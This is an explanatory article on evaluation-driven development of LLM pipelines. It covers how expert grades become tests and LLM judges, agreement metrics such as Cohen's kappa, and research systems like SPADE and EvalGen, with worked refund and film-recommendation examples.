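# Evaluation-driven development of LLM pipelines: how teams turn expert feedback into tests and LLM judges

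## What evaluation-driven development is, and how agreement with an expert is measured

Evaluation-driven development is a way of building software on large language models (LLMs), the text-generating systems behind products such as ChatGPT. The team runs a set of tests after every change to its product and uses the results to decide whether to keep the change. Ordinary software teams do this too, but LLM teams get their tests differently. Open-ended text has no single correct output that the team could write down in advance, so the team asks subject experts whether particular outputs are acceptable, then turns their judgments into tests that can run without them.

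Teams usually test an LLM pipeline, which is software that turns an input into an output using one or more model calls, often along with document search or other tools.

### A refund question

Suppose a shop uses such a pipeline as a support assistant. A customer writes that she bought headphones three weeks ago, has opened the box and wants her money back. The shop's policy allows returns within 30 days and deducts 15% for opened electronics. An engineer used to conventional software might write a unit test, which is a small program that checks one piece of behaviour. The test would store the reply "You can return them for a refund, less a 15% fee" and require the output to match it exactly.

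The assistant answers, "You're still inside the 30 days, so we'll take them back. Because the box is open, we keep 15%." The answer is right, but the test fails because the wording differs from the stored reply. It will probably fail again tomorrow on another correct wording, since a model can produce different text from the same input. The engineer could check only for "15%", but then the wrong answer "you won't pay the 15% fee" would pass. Counting shared words has the same problem, because a reply that ends "with no 15% fee" overlaps almost entirely with the stored one but would cost the shop money. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) dismissed ROUGE and BLEU, two long-used overlap scores, as ineffective for grading chatbots' answers to open-ended questions.

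Some requirements for handling a refund don't depend on wording. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, sketches a test for a nearly identical task. Code checks that the ticket ends up resolved, the refund went through and stayed within a limit, and the assistant verified the customer's identity. A second model judges whether the assistant explained the resolution clearly and based its reply on the policy it looked up.

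A trace is the record of one run, including the customer's message, the retrieved policy, the tool calls and the final reply. A test case is a stored input plus a description of a successful result. An assertion is a function that takes one output and returns pass or fail. It can be code that checks whether the refund is within the limit, or a question to a model, such as whether the reply mentions the fee. A model that answers such a question is called an LLM judge, or judge, and its rubric is the criteria and scoring instructions in its prompt. The inputs, assertions and judges make up the test suite. The golden set is separate from the suite and holds outputs that a subject-matter expert, here somebody who has handled refunds for years, has already marked pass or fail. The team uses it to test the judge rather than the assistant.

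Anthropic recommends grading with code where possible, because it is fast, cheap and repeatable, and using an LLM judge where code won't work. Code that requires an exact match can reject correct answers, even when they are numbers. On CORE-Bench, a benchmark for AI agents, the grading code rejected "96.12" because it expected "96.124991…". After researchers fixed this and other faults and made the software around the model less restrictive, Claude Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%.

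### Origins, and an unsettled name

Writing tests first goes back to extreme programming in the late 1990s, and Kent Beck gave the practice its standard form in a 2002 book on test-driven development. His later summary, *Canon TDD*, has five steps: list the scenarios to cover, turn exactly one into a runnable test, change the code until that test and all previous ones pass, tidy the design if needed, and repeat until the list is empty. Keeping all previous tests passing guards against regressions, which are cases that passed before a change and fail after it. web.dev's *Evaluation-driven development*, part of a Google course for web developers, presents the newer practice as test-driven development adapted to the uncertainty of AI.

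The older method lacked a cheap way to grade free text. In 2023 Zheng and colleagues proposed using strong models as graders, an approach they called "LLM-as-a-judge". They found that GPT-4 agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as humans agreed with each other. That figure comes from choosing the better of two chatbot answers, so it is weak evidence that a judge can tell whether a refund reply follows policy. They also found biases, such as favoring whichever answer came first. In a small test on mathematics questions, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 trials, but in only 3 when its prompt included a reference solution, so a judge of refund replies should probably have the refund policy in its prompt.

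The name came later, and people still use it in two senses. *What Is Evaluation-Driven Development?*, by Arize, a vendor of monitoring tools, calls the term "emerging vocabulary, not settled industry terminology". In the narrow sense, it means writing the evaluation before the feature exists. Anthropic's workshop *Eval-driven agent development* (2026) teaches a version close to this, in which developers start with a flaky agent, write ten cases, watch it fail, revise the prompt until the score improves, and then use the cases to block regressions. Husain and Shankar (2025) also use the narrow sense in *Should I practice eval-driven development?*, and their answer is "Generally no". They argue that models can fail in too many ways to predict, so teams should write evaluators for errors they have found. They allow an exception for known constraints, such as never mentioning a competitor.

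In the broad sense, evaluation-driven development is any process in which evaluation guides the work throughout. *Evaluation-Driven Development of LLM Agents* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2024) extends this past release. Test-driven development assumes fixed requirements and stops at deployment, whereas the paper's version keeps evaluating the running system and feeds the results back into its design. The disagreement over the narrow sense is smaller than it sounds, since Anthropic's guide also recommends that teams begin with 20 to 50 tasks drawn from real failures. The remaining disagreement is about how many of a product's failures a team can foresee, which likely varies by product.

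### The basic loop

In either sense the work goes round in a circle:

1. Collect outputs, from real users if there are any and from invented queries if not.
2. Ask an expert to pass or fail each one and to say why.
3. Read the failures, group them into types (this is error analysis), and write a check for each type worth the trouble, in code or as a judge.
4. Change the pipeline.
5. Run the whole suite again, and compare.

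An article from the technical publisher O'Reilly follows a start-up through this cycle. The start-up had a tool that answered students' questions from course documents. The team generated about 50 queries, and staff who knew the courses labelled each response helpful or not, with reasons. The labels showed that the tool did well on course content and worse on course timelines, so the team knew what to fix first. Later the experts accepted or rejected the outputs from 100 interactions, and the accepted ones became the test set. Keeping only the accepted answers is enough if the suite only compares new outputs with old good ones, but a team that wants to check an LLM judge needs the rejected answers at least as much. The case is a composite of several clients, so it illustrates the method but isn't evidence that it works.

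### Counting agreement

Before a team relies on a judge in step 5, it runs the judge on the golden set and compares its verdicts with the expert's. If they differ too much, the team revises the judge and repeats the comparison. This is called calibration. The acceptable level of disagreement depends on which measure of agreement the team uses.

Let "positive" mean that the output passes. Every output in the golden set then falls into one of four groups. True positives (TP) are outputs that both expert and judge pass, and true negatives (TN) are outputs that both fail. A false positive (FP) is a bad output that the judge lets through. A false negative (FN) is a good one that it rejects. Safety researchers often define "positive" the other way round, as the presence of a violation, which swaps the groups, so the definition is worth checking before comparing figures. With N outputs in all:

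- Raw agreement, or accuracy = (TP + TN) / N
- True positive rate (TPR) = TP / (TP + FN), the share of good outputs that the judge passes. Recall is another name for the same quantity.
- True negative rate (TNR) = TN / (TN + FP), the share of bad outputs that the judge catches
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP), the share of the judge's passes that deserve to pass
- Cohen's kappa: κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

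In the last formula, pₒ is raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often the judge and the expert each give a "pass". For two labels, pₑ is the judge's pass rate times the expert's pass rate, plus the judge's fail rate times the expert's fail rate. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

Suppose an expert passes 90 of 100 refund replies and fails 10, while a judge passes all 100. TP is 90, FP is 10, and the other two counts are zero. Raw agreement and precision are both 90%, and recall is 100%, but TNR is 0 out of 10 because the judge missed every bad reply it was meant to catch. Kappa is also 0. The judge's pass rate is 1 and the expert's is 0.9, so pₑ = 1 × 0.9 + 0 × 0.1 = 0.9, and κ = (0.9 − 0.9) / (1 − 0.9) = 0.

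*Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of legal question answering, compared an LLM judge with human raters on answers from GPT-4o. The judge and the raters agreed on 88.3% of the answers, passing 61.2% and failing 27.1%. The judge wrongly passed 0.9% and wrongly rejected 10.8%, including some that were correct but underspecified.

| Measure | Judge that passes everything | Judge in *Beyond Case Law* |
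|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 90% | 88.3% |
| TPR (recall) | 100% | 85.0% |
| TNR | 0% | 96.8% |
| Precision | 90% | 98.6% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.74 |

A judge that passes every output can have higher raw agreement with an expert than a useful judge, so agreement figures reported without the share of bad outputs call for caution. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement rates between judges and experts of 0.66 to 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. A judge that passed everything would beat that median on any golden set with fewer than 17% failures. Correcting for chance lowers the scores of decent judges too. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 models on RewardBench, a set of answer pairs with one known to be better. The small model Qwen 3 8B agreed with the labels 82.9% of the time, but its kappa, which corrects for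 chance agreement, was 0.62.

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, object that kappa depends on the mix of good and bad outputs as well as on the quality of the judge. A judge that is correct on 90% of good outputs and 90% of bad ones gets a kappa of 0.80 if half the golden set is bad, but 0.59 if a tenth of it is. They prefer balanced accuracy, the average of TPR and TNR, which is 90% in both cases and 50% for a judge that passes everything. *Seeing Clearly without Training* (2026), a study of errors in models that read satellite images, defends kappa on uneven data because it penalises a labeller that always gives the same answer. Balanced accuracy does too, so the choice between the two measures matters less than reporting TPR and TNR separately.

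The argument for balanced accuracy does bring out something important for the loop, where the aim is to compare two versions of a pipeline. If a share g of the outputs is truly good, the judge will report a pass rate of

TPR × g + (1 − TNR) × (1 − g).

When g changes, the reported rate changes by only (TPR + TNR − 1) times as much. With a TPR of 0.9 and a TNR of 0.8, a real improvement from 90% to 95% good replies shows up as 3.5 points instead of 5. With the judge that passes everything, it doesn't show up at all, because the score is 100% both before and after. A team that knows both rates can correct for the shrinkage, at least roughly.

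A team can also use the two rates to decide what to repair. In *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, Zhu (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 grade short science answers against ten-item checklists. The model's overall error rate was 4.7%, but it marked 10.4% of missing items as present and only 0.1% of present items as missing. Nearly all its mistakes were lenient, and a few checklist items accounted for many of them.

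Small golden sets measure TNR least precisely. If a judge catches 8 of 10 bad replies, a 95% confidence interval for its true TNR runs from about 49% to 94%. Narrowing that range takes more bad examples, which are slow to find in a product that mostly works.

### Reliability and validity

A judge can also be consistent but wrong. Reliability means giving the same verdict on the same output each time, while validity means measuring what the team meant to measure. According to *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (2025), random error, which varies from run to run, damages reliability, and systematic error damages validity. Usage is looser in practice. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), for example, counts validity as a component of reliability.

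A judge that passes everything is perfectly reliable, in the sense that it always gives the same verdict. Real models can also be consistent without being accurate. Norman and colleagues ran Qwen 3 8B repeatedly on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct answers. Its agreement with itself was 0.979, where 1 is perfect, but its kappa against the correct answers was 0.289. This suggests that getting the same verdicts from repeated runs is weak evidence that a judge is right.

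Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested both properties in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*. They had seven judges check scientific claims for overstatement, then edited the claims. Some edits changed only the style, so the verdict should have stayed the same. Others made the claim broader or more confident, so the verdict should have changed; human annotators confirmed the direction of these edits. At matched settings, the judges kept their verdict on 94.5% of the style edits but changed it on only 31.9% of the edits to meaning. A shop could run a similar test by changing "30 days" to "60 days" in a good reply and checking whether the verdict changes.

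An LLM judge can give wrong results because it was asked the wrong question. *A Contradiction Judge Counted Reported Teammate Errors as Hallucinations* (2026) describes a study that was meant to count false statements by cooperating AI agents. Its judge looked for any statement incompatible with the facts, so it penalized agents for reporting a teammate's mistake. Three capable judges made the same error when scored in the same way. A refund judge could make a similar mistake on a reply that repeats the customer's wrong date to correct it, and using a stronger model would not help.

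A team also can't replace the expert with consistency statistics computed from the judge's verdicts alone. Zhu calculated one such coefficient, borrowed from educational testing, for the lenient science judge and got 0.522, nearly the same as the 0.523 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. The expert's labels are limited too, because they apply only to the question the expert was answering. *LLJ Cards* (Chehbouni, Medjdoub and colleagues, 2026) points out that agreement with a chosen reference is only one part of validity, which also includes the consequences of using the scores. If the refund expert marked replies for compliance with policy, a judge that matches every label may still pass replies that confuse customers enough to make them write in again.

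## Generating tests from prompt edits and thumbs-up grades: SPADE and EvalGen

After an expert has passed and failed some outputs, someone has to turn the failures into checks, which is slow. Two research systems from 2024, SPADE and EvalGen, automated much of this work. SPADE writes assertions from a developer's edits to a prompt, while EvalGen writes them as a person grades outputs with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Both used GPT-4 to generate the assertions, and GPT-3.5 produced the outputs for EvalGen's tests, so the scores below are out of date. The difficulties have dated less because several of them came from the people rather than the models.

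### Reading a prompt's history

Developers seldom get a prompt right the first time. They run it, see something they dislike in the output, add a sentence to prevent it and run the prompt again. Shankar, Li and colleagues (2024) observed in *SPADE* that these added sentences show what developers found wrong with earlier outputs. A model may still disobey a new instruction on some inputs, so the instruction can also be turned into a test. The team, which included staff of LangChain, a company that makes software for building LLM pipelines, built SPADE to generate such tests automatically.

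Their running example is a film-streaming service that wants a short note telling a user why to watch a particular film. The developer goes through seven versions of the prompt:

| Version | Edit | Kind of edit | Test it suggests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Write a personalised note from data on the user and the film | Inclusion | The note is relevant to this user |
| 2 | Add: bring in genre, cast and themes that match the user's interests | Inclusion | The note refers to those interests |
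| 3 | Add: be concise | Quality | The note is concise |
| 4 | Change "concise" to "concise, at most 100 words" | Count | The note has 100 words or fewer |
| 5 | Replace the version 2 sentence: name the genre, and any cast shared with films the user has seen | Inclusion | The genre appears and the shared cast is correct |
| 6 | Add: mention awards or critical acclaim | Inclusion | The note mentions them |
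| 7 | Add: leave out race, ethnicity and other sensitive attributes | Exclusion | The note contains none |

A tool that read only version 7 would never propose a test for themes, because the developer removed that request in version 5. SPADE reads every edit, partly because developers often delete instructions to make a prompt cheaper to run but still expect the old behaviour. In this case, nobody can tell from the text whether the developer still expected themes or had stopped caring about them.

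To find out whether real edits look like this, Shankar and colleagues collected 19 pipelines from LangChain users, each with between 3 and 11 versions of its prompt. Two of the researchers sorted the edits into nine kinds. About 35% of the labels were structural, such as asking for a particular output format or adding a line break for readability. The other 65% concerned content: things to include or leave out, quantities, tone, steps for the model to work through, and new data to consider. Many of these translate directly into a test, though some edits, such as changing "discuss" to "explain", add nothing that can be checked. GPT-4 sorted the edits reasonably well, with an F1 score (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) of 0.81 against the researchers' labels.

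SPADE then makes two requests to GPT-4 for each edit. GPT-4 first lists criteria in plain language, then writes a Python function for each one. When a single request covered both steps, GPT-4 left out obvious tests. Some of the functions are pure code. For version 5, one looks up the film's genre in the data and checks that the word appears in the note. Others put a yes-or-no question to a model, such as whether the note gives the shared cast members correctly. When a criterion is vague, GPT-4 may write several functions for it, so "concise" could become a limit of three sentences, a limit of 25 words and a question to a judge. The developer in the example wanted 100 words, so the 25-word limit would reject nearly every good note.

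### Choosing which assertions to keep

A handful of prompt edits can produce more than 50 candidate assertions, many of them redundant or wrong. One pipeline for summarising lectures had 14 prompt versions, and 10 of the resulting assertions tested whether the summary gave the lecture's central thesis. Keeping all the candidates does not work, because a set of assertions rejects any output that fails even one of them. When Shankar and colleagues ran all the candidates together, the set rejected every output, good or bad.

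They therefore needed a way to score a whole set, and they used two quantities, both measured on outputs that a person has already labelled good or bad:

- Coverage = bad outputs that at least one assertion fails / all bad outputs
- False failure rate (FFR) = good outputs that at least one assertion fails / all good outputs

Coverage is thus the true negative rate of the set, and FFR is one minus its true positive rate. Adding an assertion can never lower coverage or FFR, so an assertion added to catch more bad outputs may also reject more good ones.

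From a candidate set F, the developer wants the smallest subset F′ that catches enough and rejects little:

minimise |F′|, subject to Coverage(F′) ≥ α and FFR(F′) ≤ τ

The developer picks α and τ. The problem is NP-hard, which means roughly that large cases can become very slow to solve exactly. But it can be written as an integer linear program, a standard form, and ordinary solvers handle problems of this size in about a second.

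A small case can be done by hand. Suppose the film service has nine labelled notes, of which 1 to 4 are bad and 5 to 9 are good, and SPADE has proposed five assertions:

| Assertion | Bad notes it fails | Good notes it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Length: at most 100 words (code) | 1, 2 | none |
| Concise: is the note concise? (judge) | 1, 2 | 5 |
| Sensitive: no race, ethnicity and so on (judge) | 3 | none |
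| Cast: shared cast members are correct (judge) | 4 | 6 |
| Genre: the genre word appears (code) | 2 | 7 |

If τ is 0.2, the set may reject at most one of the five good notes. Each assertion meets that limit alone, so a developer who checked them one at a time would keep all five. Together, though, they reject good notes 5, 6 and 7, for an FFR of 0.6. If α is 1, the set must also catch every bad note. Only Sensitive catches note 3 and only Cast catches note 4, so the set must include both. Either Length or Concise would catch note 1. Cast already rejects good note 6, and Concise would also reject good note 5, raising the FFR to 0.4, above the limit. The best set is therefore Length, Sensitive and Cast, with a coverage of 1 and an FFR of 0.2.

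If α drops to 0.75, any of three pairs of assertions is enough, including Length and Cast. A solver could return that pair and leave out the check on race and ethnicity, because the formula counts all failures equally, however serious they are. Shankar and colleagues list priorities among assertions as future work.

The formula also discards any assertion that has caught nothing yet. Suppose two more candidates are "at most 200 words" and "mentions awards", and all nine notes satisfy both. Dropping the first is harmless, since any note over 200 words also fails the 100-word check. A set of assertions S subsumes an assertion f if f catches no failure that S misses, so the 100-word check subsumes the 200-word one. Nothing in the set subsumes the awards check, so dropping it could let through notes that omit awards, a failure that didn't appear in a sample of only nine.

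The second version of SPADE deals with this by minimising |F′| + |G|, where G contains the assertions that are neither selected nor subsumed. An isolated assertion like the awards check then adds one to the total whether the solver selects it or not, so the formula no longer penalises keeping it but doesn't reward keeping it either. Code analysis can sometimes prove subsumption between two pure Python functions, but not when one of them calls a model, so SPADE uses GPT-4 to list the pairs. The labelled outputs help to catch its mistakes, because one assertion can't subsume another if some output passes the first and fails the second. On average, 82% of the pairs that SPADE accepted were correct, but the authors didn't measure how many correct pairs it missed.

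### Nine pipelines and 2,000 runs

Shankar and colleagues tested the selection step on nine pipelines, with tasks such as reviewing code, summarising earnings calls and suggesting outfits. Each had about 75 labelled outputs, and they set α to 0.6 and τ to 0.25 throughout. The baseline kept every assertion whose own FFR was within the limit. Added up and averaged over the nine pipelines, their results come to this:

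| | Baseline | SPADE, fewest assertions | SPADE with subsumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assertions kept, of 416 candidates | 235 | 18 | 168 |
| Mean coverage | 99.7% | 75% | 93% |
| Mean FFR | 32% | 12% | 10% |
| Pipelines over the FFR limit | 4 | 0 | 0 |

The baseline did worst on the outfit pipeline, where 67 individually acceptable assertions together rejected 88% of the good outputs. The paper says the subsumption version produced 14% fewer assertions and a 21% lower false failure rate, which understates the gain because both figures are differences in percentage points. In relative terms, the subsumption version kept 29% fewer assertions than the baseline and cut the mean false failure rate by about two thirds.

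These numbers still need some discounting. SPADE measured coverage and FFR on the same labels its solver had used to choose the assertions, so any solution the solver found was bound to respect the limits. Nobody knows how the sets would have done on new outputs. Six of the pipelines had also been used to build the taxonomy, and ChatGPT had invented the inputs for six of them. The version that minimises the number of assertions looks particularly fragile. For a pipeline that writes onboarding emails, it kept a single assertion, which caught every bad email in the sample because nearly all of them had the same fault.

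There are also usage figures for the first half of the system, which generates candidate assertions. The team put it online in November 2023, and people ran it more than 2,000 times on their own prompts, in fields from medicine to cooking. A run produced 3.3 assertions on average. Users pressed the download button in 48 of the runs, and nobody pressed thumbs-down. It's hard to conclude much from either number, because users could also copy the code from the screen, which the team didn't count. Most runs involved a single version of a prompt, so the public mostly used SPADE to generate tests from a finished prompt, and far fewer runs tested the idea of mining edits than the total suggests. The outfit start-up used SPADE's assertions in production, on tens of thousands of runs a day.

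Many chatbot prompts tell the model not to stray from the user's question. In the runs, GPT-4 often implemented this instruction as a search for phrases like "unrelated" in the reply, a check that an off-topic reply would easily pass. A current model would probably write a better check, and the authors saw the assertions improve as OpenAI updated GPT-4. But somebody still needs graded outputs to notice that a check is bad before replacing it.

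### EvalGen: grading while the tests are being written

SPADE doesn't consult anyone about the criteria. Three of its authors and two new colleagues then built EvalGen, which does, and Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, describe how it works. It runs inside ChainForge, an open-source tool for trying out prompts, and takes the user through these steps:

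1. The user asks for suggested criteria, writes some, or grades at least five outputs first.
2. GPT-4 proposes pass-or-fail criteria based on the prompt. The user edits, deletes and adds to them, and decides whether code or a judge will check each one.
3. GPT-4 writes several candidate assertions for every criterion, and EvalGen runs each on the stored outputs as it arrives.
4. Meanwhile the user grades outputs one at a time as good or bad, and can explain in words what is wrong with a bad one.
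5. For each criterion, EvalGen keeps the candidate that best matches the grades, within a limit on the FFR.
6. A report card compares the chosen assertions with the user's grades.

The design saves time mainly by having users grade outputs while they would otherwise be waiting. EvalGen also tries to choose informative outputs to grade. It treats an output as more suspicious for failing an assertion that most outputs pass than for failing one that nearly all outputs fail. It ranks outputs by suspicion and alternates between the most and least suspicious to get a mix of good and bad ones. In a simulation with 16 grades, Shankar and colleagues found that picking outputs at random gave much more erratic results than ranking them, though it made little difference which end of the ranking they drew from.

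Thumbs-up and thumbs-down grades are quick to give but carry limited information. EvalGen assumes that an output with a thumbs-up meets all the criteria, so a candidate check that fails that output is probably wrong. A thumbs-down doesn't show which criterion the output failed. If a user rejects a medical summary for being too long, a good privacy check will pass it and appear to have missed a failure. Grading each criterion separately would remove the ambiguity. Three participants in the later study wanted to do that, but because they found it hard to keep all the criteria in mind at once. A written critique, like those Honeycomb's expert supplied for its query tool, also shows which criterion the output failed.

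To rank assertions, EvalGen combines the two quantities from SPADE into one figure:

Alignment = 2 × Coverage × (1 − FFR) / (Coverage + (1 − FFR))

This is the harmonic mean of coverage and one minus the FFR. A harmonic mean stays close to the lower of its two numbers, so an assertion must do well on both to score high. An assertion scores 0 if it passes every output, because it catches no bad ones, or if it fails every output, because it rejects all the good ones.

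Before testing EvalGen with users, Shankar and colleagues compared it with SPADE on two pipelines. The medical pipeline extracted facts such as symptoms and medication from 84 records of doctor–patient conversations, without identifying the patient. The product pipeline used the details and reviews of 100 Amazon products to write sales descriptions, which had to leave out the reviewers' complaints.

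| Pipeline and system | Bad outputs | Assertions | Coverage | FFR | Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, EvalGen | 27 of 84 | 3 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Medical, SPADE | 27 of 84 | 5 | 0.33 | 0.10 | 48.29% |
| Product, EvalGen | 49 of 100 | 4 | 0.73 | 0.39 | 66.46% |
| Product, SPADE | 49 of 100 | 9 | 0.49 | 0.39 | 54.35% |

The last column is calculated from the two before it. For EvalGen on the product pipeline, the value is 2 × 0.73 × 0.61 / (0.73 + 0.61) = 0.6646.

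EvalGen did at least as well as SPADE with fewer assertions, even though it had only 16 graded outputs per pipeline and SPADE had all of them. Some of SPADE's extra assertions tested for things nobody had asked for, such as a neutral tone in the medical summaries. To keep complaints out of the product descriptions, SPADE used a function that searched for phrases such as "never order", while EvalGen used an LLM judge to check whether the description was positive throughout.

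However, the comparison is less favourable to EvalGen than it looks. The authors chose EvalGen's criteria, and two of them had graded every output, so they already knew what tended to go wrong. EvalGen also selects assertions differently from SPADE, and the experiment doesn't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of human criteria.

Neither system produced tests that a clinic or a shop could rely on. In the medical pipeline, both missed two thirds of the bad summaries. In the product pipeline, SPADE couldn't find any acceptable set with an FFR of 10%, so the authors raised the limit to 40%, and both systems rejected about 20 of the 51 good descriptions. Rejecting outputs by coin toss would give a coverage and an FFR of about 50% each, and hence an alignment of 50%. The medical sets score slightly lower, but they're still better than chance at their own level of strictness.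 They caught a third of the bad summaries, while random rejection with an FFR of 10% would catch only a tenth.

### Nine practitioners and one task

For the user study, Shankar and colleagues posted on Twitter and took the first nine respondents who had built LLM pipelines for a company or product. Each participant used EvalGen for up to 40 minutes on a video call while thinking aloud. They all had the same task, which was to assemble assertions to check GPT-3.5's output. The model had extracted up to three well-known entities from each of 100 tweets and described them in a sentence. The prompt included an instruction not to extract hashtags as entities. Participants could change the prompt, and three did.

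The participants liked the tool as a starting point. Eight of the nine were pleasantly surprised by the suggested criteria, and one said the tool cured the writer's block of thinking up tests. They were divided on whether the finished assertions matched their grades. On a scale of 1 to 7, they rated the match 6, 5, 3, 4, 5, 3, 1, 2 and 5, a median of 4.

Part of the trouble was that participants kept changing their minds about what a good output was. The authors named this criteria drift. (Judge drift is a different problem, in which an LLM judge moves away from the human standard.) People need criteria to grade outputs, but the participants worked out their criteria by grading. Five of the nine wanted to add a criterion after seeing a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants at first rejected any output that contained an entity other than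 a proper noun. After seeing how often that happened, they wanted to require only that most entities be proper nouns.

Hashtags also caused confusion. If a tweet contained "#Nike", one participant thought the model could list Nike as an entity as long as it dropped the symbol, and another disagreed. EvalGen gave both of them the same assertion, code that checked for the hash character, which matched the first participant's grades and contradicted the second's. More grading wouldn't have helped the second participant, because every candidate assertion relied on the same reading of the criterion. A better model might have prompted the user to choose a reading, but it couldn't have determined the right one on its own.

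Drift also makes a person's earlier grades unreliable. One participant twice failed an output they thought was fine, to stay consistent with earlier grades. If the first ten grades follow one standard and the next ten another, no assertion can agree with all twenty, so even a good assertion will get a lower alignment score.

### Can a team fix its criteria before grading?

Shankar and colleagues concluded from this that nobody can completely determine the criteria before a person has judged some outputs. A study of nine people working on one task for 40 minutes can't prove that this is impossible, but its five counterexamples are enough to refute the assumption that experienced developers know all their criteria in advance.

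The setting also made drift likely. Most participants were using someone else's prompt for a product that didn't exist, so they had no customers whose needs might have settled a question like the one about Nike. Someone who has handled refunds for years would presumably arrive with firmer views. The authors doubt that the criteria would have stopped changing with more time, because participants changed them in reaction to particular outputs, and new outputs keep coming. They compare this to a court, where new cases keep testing the meaning of old rules. That seems plausible for products whose users keep doing unexpected things, but each participant took part in only one short session, so the study has no data on whether criteria settle over time.

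The two main examples also differ in whether the participants changed their standard. The hashtag question was already there in the prompt, and a careful colleague might have raised it without seeing any outputs. In the proper-noun case, the participants did change their standard, and not obviously for the better, since they lowered it to roughly what the model already achieved. When an expert relaxes a criterion after reading outputs, the team should probably ask whether the expert has learned something about what users need or has just got used to the model's usual output.

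In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2024) asked experts and lay people in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria twice, first from the prompt alone and then after reading the output. They had five LLMs do the same. Criteria did change between the two stages, so criteria drift isn't limited to developers looking at tweets. But the experts often wrote their criteria, mostly about factual accuracy and preventing misconceptions, as soon as they had read the prompt. The criteria from all three sources became more alike after the outputs appeared, because everybody was now reacting to the same text. Szymanski and colleagues warn that, at least where a team leaves the job to LLMs, criteria drawn from a flawed answer may fit its flaws. On this evidence, it's worth asking experts for criteria both before and after they see outputs.

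A newer tool called Attune, which scores collections of texts such as essays or leases, provides a partial counterexample to drift. In *Who's Keeping Score?*, Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026) watched eight specialists in medicine, law, education and AI evaluation use it. The specialists checked the suggested criteria near the start, added or deleted a few, and rarely went back to them, but they kept changing how the criteria combined into a score. This evidence against drift is limited because Attune derives its criteria from the texts themselves, so some of the discovery that EvalGen's users did by grading had already happened. The sessions were also short again, with 35 to 40 minutes on the task. In an earlier study by Chopra and colleagues, 12 practitioners who had only a chat assistant discovered their criteria gradually, much as EvalGen's users had.

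All three studies observed people within a single sitting. Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, had 63 researchers at Duke University rate research ideas on two occasions, typically about three weeks apart. Unknown to the participants, one human-written idea appeared both times. Their two ratings of its overall quality agreed only moderately (a reliability coefficient of 0.59, where 1 is perfect). An individual's rating had to move by about 4.4 points on a ten-point scale to count confidently as a real change of view. But the weight that researchers gave to criteria such as originality and feasibility stayed much the same.

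Despite the title, this is better evidence of noise than of drift. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.12 to 1.01, which is compatible with no shift. Some apparent criteria drift in a grading session may therefore be people applying an unchanged standard unevenly. Passing or failing a refund reply is easier than rating a research idea out of ten, so those grades are probably less noisy. A team can measure the noise by slipping some already graded outputs back into the pile.

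Either way, the noise matters for automation because one round of grades is a sample of an expert's judgement, and an LLM judge can overfit to it. Zhang and colleagues tuned an LLM evaluator to the first round of ratings and used it to pick ideas for the second. The tuned evaluator agreed better with the first-round ratings, but the apparent improvement in the ideas disappeared once they allowed for the change in how people rated the idea repeated in both rounds.

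So the strong claim remains unproven, but there is good evidence for a weaker one, that people usually revise some of their criteria when they first see real outputs. This fits Husain and Shankar's advice to base evaluators on observed errors (Shankar is also the lead author on both SPADE and EvalGen). Changing a criterion also creates work. Shankar and colleagues point to teachers, who revise a rubric as they meet new mistakes and then regrade earlier papers, and they suggest that evaluation tools prompt users to do the same. One participant in their study thought everyone should have to look at 20 outputs before choosing any criteria.

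### Generated criteria since 2025

Vir, Shankar and colleagues (2025), from the same circle of researchers, worked at a larger scale in *PROMPTEVALS*. They published 2,087 developer-written prompts from LangChain's public hub, together with 12,623 criteria for checking the outputs. GPT-4o wrote the criteria in three passes. It drafted a list, added what it had missed, and then removed anything wrong, redundant or hard to check. Human reviewers had to add an average of 1.35 criteria to each first draft and remove 1.1, but after all three passes they added fewer than 0.02 per list and removed fewer than 0.2.

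Vir and colleagues also used the dataset to train small models to write criteria, since a developer who edits a prompt all day doesn't want to wait for a large model after each change. They scored the results with a form of F1 that matches each generated criterion to the reference criterion closest in meaning, so "be brief" can match "be concise". Versions of Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B trained on the dataset reached 0.82, compared with 0.68 for GPT-4o in a single pass, and took about 3 seconds per prompt instead of 9.

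GPT-4o's three-pass procedure had produced both the training examples and the reference answers, so the small models had learned to reproduce in one pass what GPT-4o did in three. Their results don't show that they understood developers better. The authors acknowledge that criteria written by an LLM may not capture what developers intend. The dataset also lacks information that the 2024 systems used. It has only one version of each prompt, so there are no edits to show what had annoyed the developer, and it has no grades to show what an expert would reject. Such criteria can test whether a model followed its instructions, but they will miss whatever the developer hadn't yet thought to ask for.

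Attune starts from the texts instead. Chopra and colleagues motivate it with two simulated casualties whose urgency GPT-4.1 rated 4 out of 4. One had no pulse and wasn't breathing, while the other, whom clinicians rated 2, had a pulse and was making eye contact. They argue that scoring each record alone makes such inconsistency likely. Attune has the model compare pairs of records and give reasons for each verdict, then merges the reasons into a list of criteria. Like SPADE, it finishes with an integer linear program, which here assigns scores that contradict as few of the comparisons as possible. When an expert drags a record to a different score, that score becomes a hard constraint, and the program adjusts the other scores around it.

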